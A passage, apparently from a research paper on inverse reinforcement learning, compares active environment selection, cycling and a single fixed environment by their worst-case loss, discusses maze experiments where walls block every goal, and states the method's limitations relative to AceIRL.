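In the experiments, active selection was barely better than cycling when ten random environments all differed from each other to a similar degree. It helped more when some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual. In that case, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations was 0.136 with the two-phase method, 0.196 with cycling and 0.244 with a single fixed environment. In a test with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the cycling phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100.

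This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders evenly over the reachable squares, which shows that they are all equally good. Skipping the cycling phase also gave better results in the random environments, so the phase that the proof requires seems longer than necessary.

All these environments were small, and the method requires their dynamics and the expert's degree of randomness to be known in advance. AceIRL does not require the dynamics in advance, but it stays in one environment, so it cannot remove the ambiguity that remains there once the dynamics are known.
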